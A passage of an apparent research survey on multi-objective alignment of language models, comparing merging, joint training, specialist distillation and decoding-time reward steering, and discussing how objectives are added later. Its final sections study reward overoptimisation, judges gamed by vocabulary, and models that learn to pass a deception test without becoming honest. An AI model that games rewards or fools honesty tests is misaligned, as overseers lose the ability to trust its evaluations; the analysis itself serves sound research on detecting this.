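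Much of the shared adapter's disadvantage came from averaging the loss over the tokens in each output, which gave the role that wrote short outputs an outsized influence on the shared parameters. When Zeng and colleagues reweighted the roles by output length, the shared adapter learned almost as fast as the separate ones, and its peak performance was within noise of theirs. A joint run on long maths solutions and short formatted answers could have the same hidden imbalance. Zeng and colleagues trained each configuration only once and did not match total compute, so their comparison has some of the same weaknesses.

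**Conflict between objectives** is the explanation most closely tied to the theory. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, honesty and harmlessness conflicted for Mistral, where training on either one lowered the other by about 5%. The Qwen specialists show little sign of conflict. Any two of them had changed many of the same parameters (an overlap of about 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 by chance), and their changes to those shared parameters pointed in slightly similar directions.

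The second MAH-DPO test comes closest to isolating the effect of conflict, because it kept the base model, methods and scoring the same. Merging caught up with MAH-DPO on the conflicting pairs, as expected if conflict hurts joint training. But that test also used less than a twentieth as many pairs, so the amount of data could be responsible. And conflict doesn't always favour merging. MAESTRO, Lee and colleagues' conditioned model, beat rewarded soups on helpfulness and harmlessness rewards that usually disagreed.

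**The training method** is the explanation that these two studies cannot test. Yang and colleagues used DPO for every model, and *To Mix or To Merge* used GRPO for every specialist and for the joint run. The DPO study trained on fixed pairs for conflicting values, while the GRPO study trained on the model's own answers for compatible skills, so any effect of the method cannot be separated from the effect of conflict. Separating them would require comparing merging with joint training four times, using each method on both conflicting and compatible objectives.

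### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison needs the same starting model, data, rewards and training algorithm for both approaches. Each should also get the same total GPU-hours, including those spent on runs to choose settings and on scoring candidate merges. If one approach gets eight attempts at each training run, the other should get eight too.

A fair comparison also needs a strong method from each side. Plain averaging scored more than seven points below the TIES merge on Qwen, and pooled DPO fell far behind other joint methods on conflicting pairs. The joint training that Chen and colleagues used for image generators did well on two rewards but barely improved the third. Beating any one of these weak versions is little evidence against the general approach.

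Researchers should choose the merging rule, data mixture and stopping point on validation data, then report results on a separate test set. They should report every objective so that readers can see whether one model dominates another or makes a different trade-off. On Llama, the best mixture is more helpful and safer on dangerous prompts, while RESM is more honest and refuses less, so neither dominates. If users will set their own weights, the comparison should cover whole Pareto fronts, not only equal weights. At least one judge should not have been used in training.

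Detecting a small difference between two models takes many prompts. If one model scores 50% and the other 51%, researchers would need about 20,000 prompts for each, drawn independently, for the gap to equal two standard errors. Giving both models the same prompts reduces that number. More prompts don't remove the variation between training runs, so each approach also needs several runs with different random seeds. When a single joint run takes 10,000 GPU-hours, researchers may be able to afford the repeated runs only with smaller models.

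## How do developers fold separately trained specialists into one released model?

Most developers want to release one model rather than a dozen specialists. In 2026, several built that model with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). A student model generates answers and learns to match the token probabilities that the specialists, its teachers, assign to them. In the earlier comparison on maths, coding and three other skills, distilling the specialists worked about as well as joint training but took more GPU-hours.

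### How the distillation works

The developer trains every specialist from the same general model, and a copy of that model usually becomes the student. The student answers a prompt from one domain, such as maths. The maths specialist then reads the answer and, at every position, gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards them by minimising

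L(θ) = average over x, y and t of KL( π_θ(·|x, y_<t) ‖ π_d(·|x, y_<t) )

Here y is the student's answer to prompt x, y_<t is the part of it before position t, and π_d is the specialist for the prompt's domain. If p is the student's probability distribution at one position and q is the specialist's, the divergence there is the sum of p(v) · log[p(v)/q(v)] over every token v in the vocabulary. This is called the *reverse* KL divergence because the student's probabilities come first.

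Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =" and only three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Student, p | Specialist, q | p · log(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 50% | 90% | −0.29 |
| 54 | 40% | 5% | +0.83 |
| 48 | 10% | 5% | +0.07 |

The loss at this position is 0.61, mostly because the student makes "54" eight times too likely. If the student's probabilities move to 80%, 10% and 10%, the loss falls to 0.04.

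A version that takes less compute uses only the token that the student wrote. If that was "54", log(q/p) is −2.1 and training makes the token less likely; if it was "56", the value is +0.59 and training makes it more likely. Averaged over the student's own choices, these values equal the negative of the full loss, so both versions optimize the same objective, but the single-token version is noisier.

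A developer could also collect answers from the specialists and fine-tune the student to copy them. The student would only practise continuing text that a specialist wrote. Once released, it has to continue its own text, and after one mistake that text may be unlike anything it was trained on. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the South Korean company Upstage, gives this mismatch, called exposure bias, as the reason to have the student write the answers during training. If the student has just written "54", training on the specialist's probabilities for the next token can teach it how to recover.

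But the specialist may not have been trained on such text either, so its probabilities may be a poor guide. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the KwaiKAT team, describes how distillation became unstable on long agent tasks as the student's text moved away from what the specialist was trained on. The team therefore gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 to account for this drift.

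### What developers did and what they measured

The third report in the table, *Motif 3* (2026), describes a 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies. Abstention means that the model declines to answer when it doesn't know.

| Model | Specialists | Teachers for safety and preference | What the student matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open 2 (July) | 12 | Separate ones for instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention | Probabilities of all 196,608 tokens |
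| Motif 3 (August) | 7 | One for dialogue, instruction following and safety; another for long texts and abstention | Probability of the token it wrote |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 (July) | 5 | None | Token probabilities, weighted for drift |

Motif 3's developers had 13 kinds of reward, which differed greatly in how long they took to compute and how much they varied. They grouped related rewards into six reinforcement learning runs, each producing one specialist, to avoid optimising one model against all 13 at once. They trained a seventh specialist, for software engineering, on worked examples. The KwaiKAT team chose distillation over merging because of what it calls a see-saw effect, in which improving performance in one domain worsens it in another.

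Upstage uses only the KL divergence during distillation, with no reward. It argues that a specialist's probabilities already reflect the reward it trained on. The formula behind DPO supports this, since it recovers the reward from the trained model's probabilities. Upstage adds that the student can't exploit a reward at this stage because there is none. However, if a teacher learned to exploit a flaw in its reward, the student can still inherit that behavior. The student is also unlikely to surpass its teachers, which Upstage accepts because the method needs only one answer per prompt instead of a group.

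Two other reports describe variants. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 also distils over the full vocabulary. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra adds an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher for areas that no specialist covers.

The published results reveal little about how distillation affects safety and preference. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* has no scores from before distillation and no safety benchmark, even though Upstage trained a specialist for safety. The closest evidence is a blind comparison of Solar Open 2 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar Open 2 won 44.1% of the turns and lost 26.6%, and its widest leads were on alignment, honesty and safety. Upstage attributes those leads to the model's grasp of Korean norms, such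 as which requests count as harmful in Korea. Because the comparison didn't include the safety specialist, it can't show whether the released model is as safe as that specialist.

The results table for *Motif 3* likewise compares the finished model with other companies' models and includes no safety benchmarks. On a test related to abstention, Motif 3 answered 30.1% of factual questions correctly and scored 71.6 for avoiding false answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 42.9% and 5.9. This suggests that some caution survived distillation, but without the student's score before distillation, one can't tell how much of it came from the specialist.

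### Merging before distilling

The two November studies do give scores from before and after, for skills that largely don't conflict. Chang and colleagues trained five specialists from one vision-language model, for tasks such as science problems, reading documents and finding buttons on a screen. They then distilled the same specialists into students with different starting points and averaged the scores over 19 benchmarks:

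| Student's starting point | Before distillation | After 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared base model | 58.1 | 66.5 |
| One model fine-tuned on all five domains | 65.9 | 69.0 |
| Equal merge of the specialists | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Merge with hand-tuned coefficients | 68.5 | 69.8 |
| Strongest single specialist | 68.4 | 69.7 |

Using the best specialist in each domain would score 70.9. The equal merge, which took no training, started at 67.7, the score the base model reached after 200 updates. Tuning the merge's coefficients raised the starting score, but the advantage disappeared within 50 updates. A developer who plans to distil can therefore probably skip the large search over blends that post-hoc selection would involve.

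Two of the five specialists in this test, including the strongest, started from models already fine-tuned on several domains, so the specialists were not fully separate. When Chang and colleagues repeated the test with four narrow specialists, starting from the merge still beat starting from the strongest specialist, by 1.4 points after 100 updates.

Liang and colleagues studied specialists that had moved further from their common start. Their six had each gone through large-scale supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, for skills such as following instructions, reasoning and business tasks. The table shows the average score and the share of the specialists' gain that each method recovered:

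| Method | Average score | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Student before consolidation | 70.10 | 0% |
| Equal merge | 70.96 | 24.1% |
| Distillation on specialists' answers | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Plain MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES merge | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| IM-MOPD, the best earlier method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Branch and Consolidate | 73.57 | 97.0% |
| Matching specialist on each skill | 73.67 | 100% |

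The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists were only 3.57 points better than the student on average, so the method's lead over IM-MOPD is 0.62 points. The scores for four of the six skills also come from the company's internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check. In a second test with public models and data, based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method recovered 97.5% and IM-MOPD 94.1%.

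Plain MOPD lowered the score on agentic business tasks from 72.9 to 69.3, even though the student had a teacher for those tasks.

Liang and colleagues trace part of the problem to low overlap between the tokens that the student and the specialist teaching it rate most likely. The student has trouble learning from a specialist that gives high probability to tokens the student rates as unlikely. To measure overlap, they take each model's 32 most likely tokens at the same position and calculate the share that appears on both lists. Merging all the specialists into the student before distillation raised the overlap for general reasoning from 68.8% to 75.3%, and the other five overlaps by 2.5 to 5.6 points. The main distillation stage recovered 91.3% of the gain with the merge and 71.4% without it.

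A high overlap doesn't guarantee a good student. When Liang and colleagues trained on random prompts instead of prompts that only the specialist had solved, the overlap was higher and the loss lower, but the student recovered only 77.4%. The two models probably already agreed on most random prompts, so the student had little to learn from them. Chang and colleagues had the same problem when they fitted merging coefficients to the specialists' probabilities. The loss fell steadily from 0.73 to 0.44, but the benchmark score never rose above that of the equal merge. A developer who chose checkpoints by distillation loss could easily pick the wrong one.

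### Which details of distillation matter

The studies found that the student needs more than the probability of the token it wrote. In Liang and colleagues' test, using only that probability cut recovery from 91.3% to 72.6%. In Chang and colleagues' test, it raised the merged model's score from 67.6 to only 68.1. Using the 16 most likely tokens gave 69.6 and the full vocabulary gave 69.4, so the full vocabulary doesn't seem necessary. Motif 3 used only the written token's probability, so it may have lost some of its specialists' abilities.

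Training the student on its own answers helped less consistently. Chang and colleagues' merged student scored 69.8 when trained on its own answers and 68.6 when trained on fixed answers from the specialists. They also cite an October 2026 study by Roy Xie and colleagues, in which carefully tuned training on fixed answers matched MOPD for text specialists that shared a base model.

In Liang and colleagues' test, averaging the loss over all tokens instead of giving every specialist equal weight reduced recovery from 91.3% to 60.7%. Averaging over tokens gives more weight to specialists whose domains call for long answers. Answers averaged 5,400 tokens for agentic business tasks and 1,100 for perception. With equal numbers of prompts, the business specialist would supply 30% of the tokens and the perception specialist 6%, and these shares act as unintended preference weights. The imbalance would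 be worse for safety, since a 50-token refusal would count for about a hundredth as much as a 5,500-token reasoning answer.

Chang and colleagues, by contrast, averaged over all tokens and got good results. They also tried Open-MOPD, which uses three mechanisms to balance the specialists, and found that removing those mechanisms raised the score from 68.5 to 69.0. The two groups' results may differ because Liang and colleagues' specialists had moved further from their starting point or because their run was three times as long. Either could have made uneven weights more damaging. The merged start can't explain the disagreement, because both groups' students had one.

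Distillation can also erase what the student has already learned. Liang and colleagues guard against this with an extra teacher, a frozen copy of the merged starting model, which supervises about a sixth of the new prompts. Without it, recovery fell to 60.8%. If a developer has no safety specialist, this kind of teacher may be the only part of distillation that protects refusals learned earlier, provided the prompts it supervises include dangerous requests.

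Improving one skill at the end slightly weakened others, even though the skills were compatible. General reasoning still lagged after the main stage, so Liang and colleagues merged in the general-reasoning specialist again and distilled for ten more updates. General reasoning rose from 96.9% to 99.6% of the specialist's score, mostly because of a single maths benchmark, while business understanding and domain reasoning each lost almost a point. The whole procedure took 585 GPU-hours, not counting the training of the specialists.

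### Can developers skip the distillation?

Merging alone closed 74% of the gap between the base model and the best specialists in Chang and colleagues' test. In the October study by Roy Xie and colleagues, merging also recovered most of the specialists' gains without any training. But an equal merge recovered only about a quarter of the gain in both of Liang and colleagues' settings. Liang and colleagues think the stronger results depend on specialists staying close to the model they all started from, as they often do after reinforcement learning on a single domain.

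Another October 2026 paper, by Kaiyuan Liu and colleagues, links the MOPD loss to a form of merging. The reason is easiest to see with one parameter θ. Close to specialist i, whose own value is θᵢ, the KL divergence is approximately ½Fᵢ(θ − θᵢ)², where Fᵢ (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the model's probabilities respond to the parameter. The sum of these losses is smallest at

θ = (F₁θ₁ + … + F_mθ_m) / (F₁ + … + F_m)

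In the earlier one-parameter example, where one objective was four times as steep as the other, this formula gives the joint optimum that an equal merge missed. For specialists that lie close together, distillation is therefore roughly equivalent to a merge with a separate coefficient for every parameter. The approximation fails as the specialists move apart, and distillation can then improve more on a merge.

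### When one prompt needs two teachers

Upstage and Motif Technologies send each prompt to a single teacher, so adding specialists doesn't increase the amount of teacher computation, which depends on the number of answers. In both November studies, the choice of teacher depends on which specialist's training data the prompt came from. This works for a maths problem but is less suited to a prompt that calls for both helpfulness and caution. For example, if someone asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, a good reply names the combinations to avoid without becoming a recipe.

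In the earlier example with three answers and β = 0.2, the helpful specialist wrote the harmful answer 81% of the time, and the harmless specialist wrote the useless one just as often. If all such requests go to one of these specialists, whichever one it is, a student that matches it perfectly will write its bad answer just as often and the careful reply only 18% of the time.

Now suppose that half of these requests come from each specialist's data and that nothing in the wording tells the student which half a request belongs to. Training then minimises

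½ KL(p ‖ q₁) + ½ KL(p ‖ q₂)

which is smallest when p is proportional to √(q₁q₂). This is the geometric mean from the theory of combining specialists, and it raises the careful reply to 58%. A student that copied the specialists' written answers would learn the plain average instead, with 41% for the harmful answer, 41% for the useless one and 18% for the careful reply. Reverse KL can thus produce a good compromise, but only by accident, and with weights set by how many such requests each dataset happens to contain.

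A developer could do this deliberately by having both specialists score the same answer and weighting the two divergences by the preference weights. This would double the teachers' work on those prompts and set the trade-off before release. Because each update holds the student's answer fixed, it would also have the same error as mixing specialists one token at a time, and a weak KL penalty could again leave the careful reply without a reliable probability. Chang and colleagues mention newer methods that choose a teacher for each token or use the other teachers as critics, but the methods they tested change only how much each domain counts. Neither November study includes a safety specialist, so we can't tell from them how often single routing goes wrong on dangerous requests.

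Motif 3 handles the conflict earlier, by training one chat specialist on harmful, sensitive and ordinary requests together. The compromise then depends on that specialist's rewards, which can have side effects. For Korean chat, a reply that passes the quality checks gets a reward of 0.5 if it is shorter than 256 tokens and 1.5 if it has between 512 and 1,023. If the rule also covers dangerous requests, a brief refusal gets a third of the reward for a long, careful reply, even if the extra length doesn't help.

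Grouping related objectives still leaves some overlap between specialists. Motif 3's abstention specialist gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, about 1/3 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Leaving aside partly correct answers, which get about 2/3, guessing is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above one in three. The science specialist is trained on whether its answers are correct, and if it gets no reward for declining, any guess is worth making. A hard science question could go to either specialist, and whether the student learns to guess or to admit that it doesn't know depends on which one the question is routed to.

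## Can an objective be added later without retraining everything?

Suppose a developer has aligned a model to be helpful, harmless and concise, and then finds that it guesses when it doesn't know an answer. Honesty becomes a fourth objective. How much of the earlier work survives depends on the approach:

| Approach | Runs for three objectives | New runs for the fourth | What the developer still needs |
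|---|---|---|---|
| One run per trade-off, in steps of 0.1 | 66 | 220 | All the old prompts and rewards |
| Merged specialists | 3 | 1, then a new merge | The old specialists' parameters |
| Distilled specialists | 3, plus distillation | 1, plus a new distillation | The old specialists and prompts from their domains |
| Bone Soups | 3 | 4, if every blended reward is to include honesty | All the old prompts and rewards |
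| Joint training at fixed weights | 1 | 1, on all four objectives | All the old data or rewards |
| Conditioned model | 1 | 1, on all four objectives | All the old data or rewards |

Adding honesty expands the grid from 66 runs to 286. The original 66 remain valid for users who give honesty no weight, and the other 220 would take about 2,050 GPU-hours at Lee and colleagues' rate.

Adding an objective by merging requires training only one new specialist, but this may save little computing over retraining a conditioned model. In one test with two objectives, training the whole conditioned model took no more computing than training one specialist, though a model with four objectives might need longer training. Merging also doesn't require the old training data, which may be private or lost. If the new specialist has a coefficient of zero, the merged model is exactly the old one. Retraining a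 conditioned model can change the answers even for users who give the new objective no weight, so the developer has to repeat the old safety tests for them too.

### Steering a frozen model

The developer can also leave the main model unchanged and adjust its token probabilities as it generates text. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) does this with a separate reward model for each objective.

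An ordinary reward model scores finished answers, so it is awkward to use for choosing the next token. Either it has to score fragments unlike its training data, or the system has to draft a continuation for every candidate token. GenARM's reward model is a language model, and its reward for an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives the answer's tokens. It is trained on preference pairs using DPO's loss without the terms for the starting model. With 7-billion-parameter models, GenARM generated 128 tokens in 7.3 seconds, while a method that drafts continuations took 131 seconds.

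If ρᵢ is the reward model for objective i and π₀ is the frozen main model, the probability of the next token is

p(token | text) ∝ π₀(token | text) · ρ₁(token | text)^(w₁/β) · … · ρ_m(token | text)^(w_m/β)

A new objective adds one more factor to the weighted product of token probabilities, and the existing reward models stay as they are. Suppose the main model would start its answer with "Sure" 70% of the time and "Sorry" 30%. The helpfulness reward model gives these tokens 80% and 20%, and the harmlessness reward model gives them 10% and 90%. With β = 1 and equal weights, "Sure" falls to 61%. If honesty is then added, all three objectives are weighted equally, and the honesty reward model gives both tokens the same probability, "Sure" rises to 64% because helpfulness and harmlessness now have smaller weights. The developer could avoid this by keeping the old exponents and adding a new one,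 since the formula works even if the weights don't sum to one.

Xu and colleagues prove that a reward model of this form can represent any ranking of whole answers. But GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token, so it has the same error as multi-objective decoding (MOD).

In a test on general human preferences, GPT-4 judged GenARM's answers better than those of a DPO-trained model 48% of the time and worse 45% of the time. On helpfulness and harmlessness, with the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, GenARM's Pareto front was better than that of rewarded soups and about as good as that of separate joint runs. To trace this front, Xu and colleagues raised the exponent on harmlessness as high as 5 but the exponent on helpfulness only as high as 1. Separately trained reward models may therefore need rescaling before their weights produce the trade-offs users expect, and a developer would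 have to repeat this for each new objective.

A small reward model can also steer a much larger main model. Steering a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model from the same family achieved more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training would have given the larger model. A developer may therefore be able to upgrade the main model and keep the same reward models, which isn't possible with merged specialists.

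### One reward model for each objective, or one for all

GenARM trains its reward models separately, so the choice between separate and shared training comes up again at this level. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replace them with a single reward model that receives the preference weights. Its adapter has two parts:

W = W₀ + s·( B₁C₁A₁ + B₂C₂(w)A₂ )

The first part is the same for every user. In the second, a linear layer computes the small matrix C₂ from the weights w. Like other conditioned models, the model trains on randomly drawn values of w, and each step uses a batch of data from every objective. Decoding then needs only one extra factor, ρ(token | text, w)^(1/β).

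Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, share more. One adapter produces features h for all the objectives, and the weights only scale and shift them:

h′ = (1 + γ(w)) · h + η(w)

The method computes γ and η from a weighted average of the embeddings of short descriptions, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing."

Their tests give these hypervolumes. The last two columns are for the assistant task, which has three objectives:

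| Method | Safety, 7B main model | Safety, 65B main model | Assistant, 13B main model | Seconds for 128 tokens | Trained parameters, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 68.5 | – | – | – | – |
| MOD | 88.7 | – | – | – | – |
| GenARM | 97.7 | 111.7 | 97.4 | 18.6 | 18.9 |
| PARM | 109.0 | 120.9 | 119.2 | 8.7 | 6.3 |
| UniARM | 129.2 | 131.8 | 125.6 | 8.7 | 6.3 |

The shared reward models did better throughout, but they trained for two or three epochs, while GenARM's reward models trained for only one. Training length can't explain the whole difference, because in Lin and colleagues' own assistant test, where every reward model trained for one epoch, PARM's hypervolume was 82 and GenARM's was 44. In their safety test, PARM scored 113 and GenARM 99. PARM's score fell to 104 when they gave the adapter's whole capacity to the part that depends on the weights, so features common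 to all the objectives seem to account for much of its lead.

GenARM also follows the user's weights less closely than its hypervolume suggests. In Xie and colleagues' safety test, its average weighted reward was 1.78, compared with 2.36 for MOD, 2.75 for PARM and 3.58 for UniARM. These scores may favour UniARM because the reward models that produced them also labelled training pairs for it.

Lin and colleagues say that PARM is m times faster than GenARM for m objectives, but this leaves out the time spent running the main model. In a test with three objectives, the main model had 7 billion parameters and each reward model had 1.1 billion. GenARM ran three reward models alongside the main model, for a total of 10.3 billion parameters per token, while PARM ran only one, for a total of 8.1 billion. By that count PARM should be 1.27 times faster, and they measured 1.24.

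Adding a fourth objective requires one new reward model with GenARM, but with PARM it requires retraining on the data for all four. The retraining takes fairly little compute because the main model stays frozen, so the need for the old data matters more than the compute. UniARM's parameters don't depend on the number of objectives, so a developer could give it a description of a new objective without retraining, but Xie and colleagues didn't test this.

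Researchers still use a separate reward model for each objective, as in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026). *MATO* (2026) argues that obtaining such models takes substantial resources whenever users' preferences change.

### Naming the new objective in the prompt

An earlier method, *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is meant to add an objective without even a new reward model. It trains a second model to rewrite the first model's answers according to objectives described in the second model's prompt.

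The training data come from ordinary preference pairs. If one answer is more honest and the other is funnier, the rewriter learns to turn the funnier answer into the more honest one when the prompt specifies honesty, and the reverse when it specifies humour. The requested objectives change from example to example, so the rewriter has to use their descriptions.

Yang and colleagues trained a rewriter on four objectives (instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness) and then added six new ones to the prompt, one at a time. GPT-4 compared the rewritten answers of LLaMA-2-Chat-70B with the dataset's reference answers. The 7-billion-parameter rewriter raised the win rate by 25 percentage points on specificity, 14.5 on factuality and 17.5 on readability. Larger rewriters did much better. Across all six new objectives, the win rate averaged 48.5% with the 7-billion-parameter rewriter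 and 61.25% with a 13-billion-parameter one. A 1.1-billion-parameter rewriter brought little improvement on most of them.

This is the most direct evidence here on objectives that a method never trained on, but those objectives were not entirely new. Being factual is close to being truthful, and a language model learns roughly what "readable" means during pretraining. A company's private rules about tone would be a harder test. On the new objectives, Yang and colleagues also compared the rewritten answers only with the unedited ones, so their test doesn't show how well the 70-billion-parameter model would have done if prompted to revise its own answers. The 7-billion-parameter rewriter beat that approach on six of the seven trained objectives.

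MetaAligner takes a list of objectives without weights, so users can't ask for 70% of one and 30% of another. Rewriting every answer also roughly doubles the compute needed to generate it.

### Building on existing specialists

Hierarchical Experts, a 2025 method from Li, Du and colleagues, starts from existing specialist models, including ones published by others. It compresses each specialist's task vector into a low-rank adapter. For a maths specialist built on LLaMA-2-7B, the researchers removed the smallest 40% of the weight changes, kept the 128 strongest components and multiplied the result by 1.9. The adapter raised accuracy on school maths from 26% to about 68%, close to the original specialist's 71%.

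The method then merges specialists at chosen weights, such as equal ones, to make extra adapters for the middle of the front. Small routers in each layer set how much each adapter contributes for each input. Only the routers need training, and they have about 8 million parameters for three objectives. Generating an answer takes 1.23 times as much compute as with one model, compared with 3.1 times for MOD.

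Li and colleagues argue that a new objective needs no retraining of the existing parts, because weights of (0.5, 0.5) become (0.5, 0.5, 0). This preserves the old trade-offs, but a user who gives the new objective some weight needs adapters, and probably a router, that cover the new combinations. Li and colleagues don't report testing an added objective. Their results on "unseen" data use new sets of prompts with the same objectives of helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

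On those prompts, the method came first in 11 of 14 comparisons. Two of its three losses were on helpfulness and harmlessness together, so good specialists and a router were evidently not enough where the objectives conflict most. On one dataset, it scored 3.05 for helpfulness alone and 2.25 for harmlessness alone, but only 1.02 when asked for both. On the other, it scored 0.66 for both, below rewarded soups (0.74) and every other method tested.

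### When the new objective interacts with the old ones

The main objection to adding objectives one at a time is that each new part is trained without information about the existing parts. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) cites interference between objectives as one reason earlier modular methods failed to make models helpful, harmless and honest at the same time.

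In theory, conflict between objectives does no damage by itself, because the product rule for ideal specialists holds for any number of objectives. But a new objective can still upset the old balance. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, an equal mixture of the helpful and harmless specialists wrote the careful reply 58% of the time and the harmful answer 21%. Suppose the developer adds conciseness, and the careful reply scores 0 on it because it is long, while the harmful and useless answers score 1. With a third of the weight on each objective, the careful reply falls to 16% and the harmful answer rises to 42%. The harmful answer becomes as likely as the careful reply once conciseness has a sixth of the weight.

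Joint training at the same weights would aim for the same result, so the developer has to reconsider the old weights with either approach. Splitting the remaining weight between helpfulness and harmlessness in the old proportions isn't safe. Yang and colleagues saw a milder case when they also asked MetaAligner for fairness, which made its answers less readable and less factual.

With modular methods, an honesty specialist may also, in practice, assign unreliable probabilities to the careful replies that the old combination favours. Joint training can sample such replies and score them on all four objectives. The problem matters less for a new skill with its own prompts, such as using a calculator, than for honesty, which applies to the same answers as helpfulness and harmlessness.

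The comparisons of GenARM, PARM, UniARM and Hierarchical Experts all fix the objectives in advance, so they show how well each method combines a known set but don't measure how much performance is lost when an objective is added later. Researchers could measure this by training a system on three objectives, adding a fourth, and comparing it with a system trained on all four from the start.

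## Which objectives should be kept out of training and used only to choose?

A developer who wants an honest model can use an honesty score as a reward during training, or keep it out of training and use it only to choose among finished models. Rewarding honesty should produce more honest models, but it also rewards dishonest answers that score well. A score kept out of training can expose such errors, so a developer who trains on every available measure has none left for this check.

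### How far a choice can exploit a score

Picking one of n models passes at most log₂(n) bits of information from the score to the released model. That is 4.3 bits for 20 models and 12.5 for the 5,720 merging candidates in the earlier example. Training uses the score far more often. One GRPO run in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, made about 15,000 reward calls. Even if each call returned only pass or fail, the run could receive up to 15,000 bits.

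Choosing among n independently trained models also makes any flaw at most n times as likely as in a single model. If one run in 1,000 produces a model that fools the honesty test, the best-scoring of 20 models will have that flaw at most 2% of the time. Training on the test could make the flaw almost certain, because each update builds on the last. But if half the candidates can fool the test, and fooling it gets the top score, the chosen model will almost certainly be one of them.

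### Should a misalignment test stay out of training?

Suppose 10% of a developer's training runs produce an honest model, and 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones pass a test for deception. Of 100 runs, nine honest models and nine dishonest ones pass. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another until one passes, that model has a 50% chance of being honest, and the process takes 5.6 runs on average. If the developer instead trains on the test, and every model learns to pass without becoming more honest, the chance stays at 10%.

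The main objection is that training on the test might also make models more honest. Bayes' rule shows what matters:

odds of honesty after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | honest) / P(pass | dishonest)

In the example, the held-back test raises the odds that a model is honest from 1 to 9 to even, or 50%. Training on the test may make it useless for telling honest models from dishonest ones, but it can also make more of the models honest to begin with. If it raised their share to 60%, the developer would be better off even with a useless test. This is more plausible early in training, when a model may not yet be able to fake honesty.

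The calculation also assumes that each run has an independent chance of producing an honest model, although runs by one team usually share data, methods and a starting model. In the extreme case, either every run gives an honest model (a 10% chance) or none does (90%). If the test's mistakes are independent across runs, a pass on the first run still means a 50% chance of honesty. If the first pass comes on the second run, the chance is only 10%, and on the third it is about 1%. A developer who retries until a model passes ends up with an honest one 10% of the time, the same as without a test. Changing the training recipe after each failure might help, but the developer would then be using the test to guide training, though slowly.

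### How a reward and a truer measure diverge

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model optimises an imperfect reward. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

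If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β reflects how quickly its errors take over. Each method has its own values of α and β. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves that under fairly general conditions, best-of-n moves at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the starting model (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *APLOT* (2025) tested reward models on answers from Qwen2.5-7B. Beyond 2 nats, which corresponds to about 19 samples, several of the reward models stopped improving the gold score or made it worse. On Gao and colleagues' curve, a gain that peaked at 19 samples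 would vanish at about 8,100. However, best-of-19 makes a separate choice for every prompt, so it has far more opportunity to exploit errors than a single choice among 19 models.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so they warn against using KL divergence, which measures that distance, to compare the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods had fairly similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Choosing is therefore safer mainly because developers usually do much less optimisation that way, not because it is a gentler kind of optimisation.

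A small change can also do damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, with no gain in the precision of finding defects. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the reward rose and the logged KL stayed below 0.01. (If that log averages over tokens, the divergence over whole answers was much larger.)

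More preference data delays the problem, but it takes a lot more data to make a modest difference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only 40%.

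### Using a better judge to decide when to stop

The same divergence appeared in recent experiments where a language model graded answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to a separate set of questions. This stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token, so they used it only for these checks.

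On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. A constant bias in either judge could not produce that pattern. They also tried hiding a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying any one criterion. The table gives the stronger judge's scores:

| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
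|---|---|---|
| Medical, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical, about half the criteria hidden | 31.5 | 30.1 |
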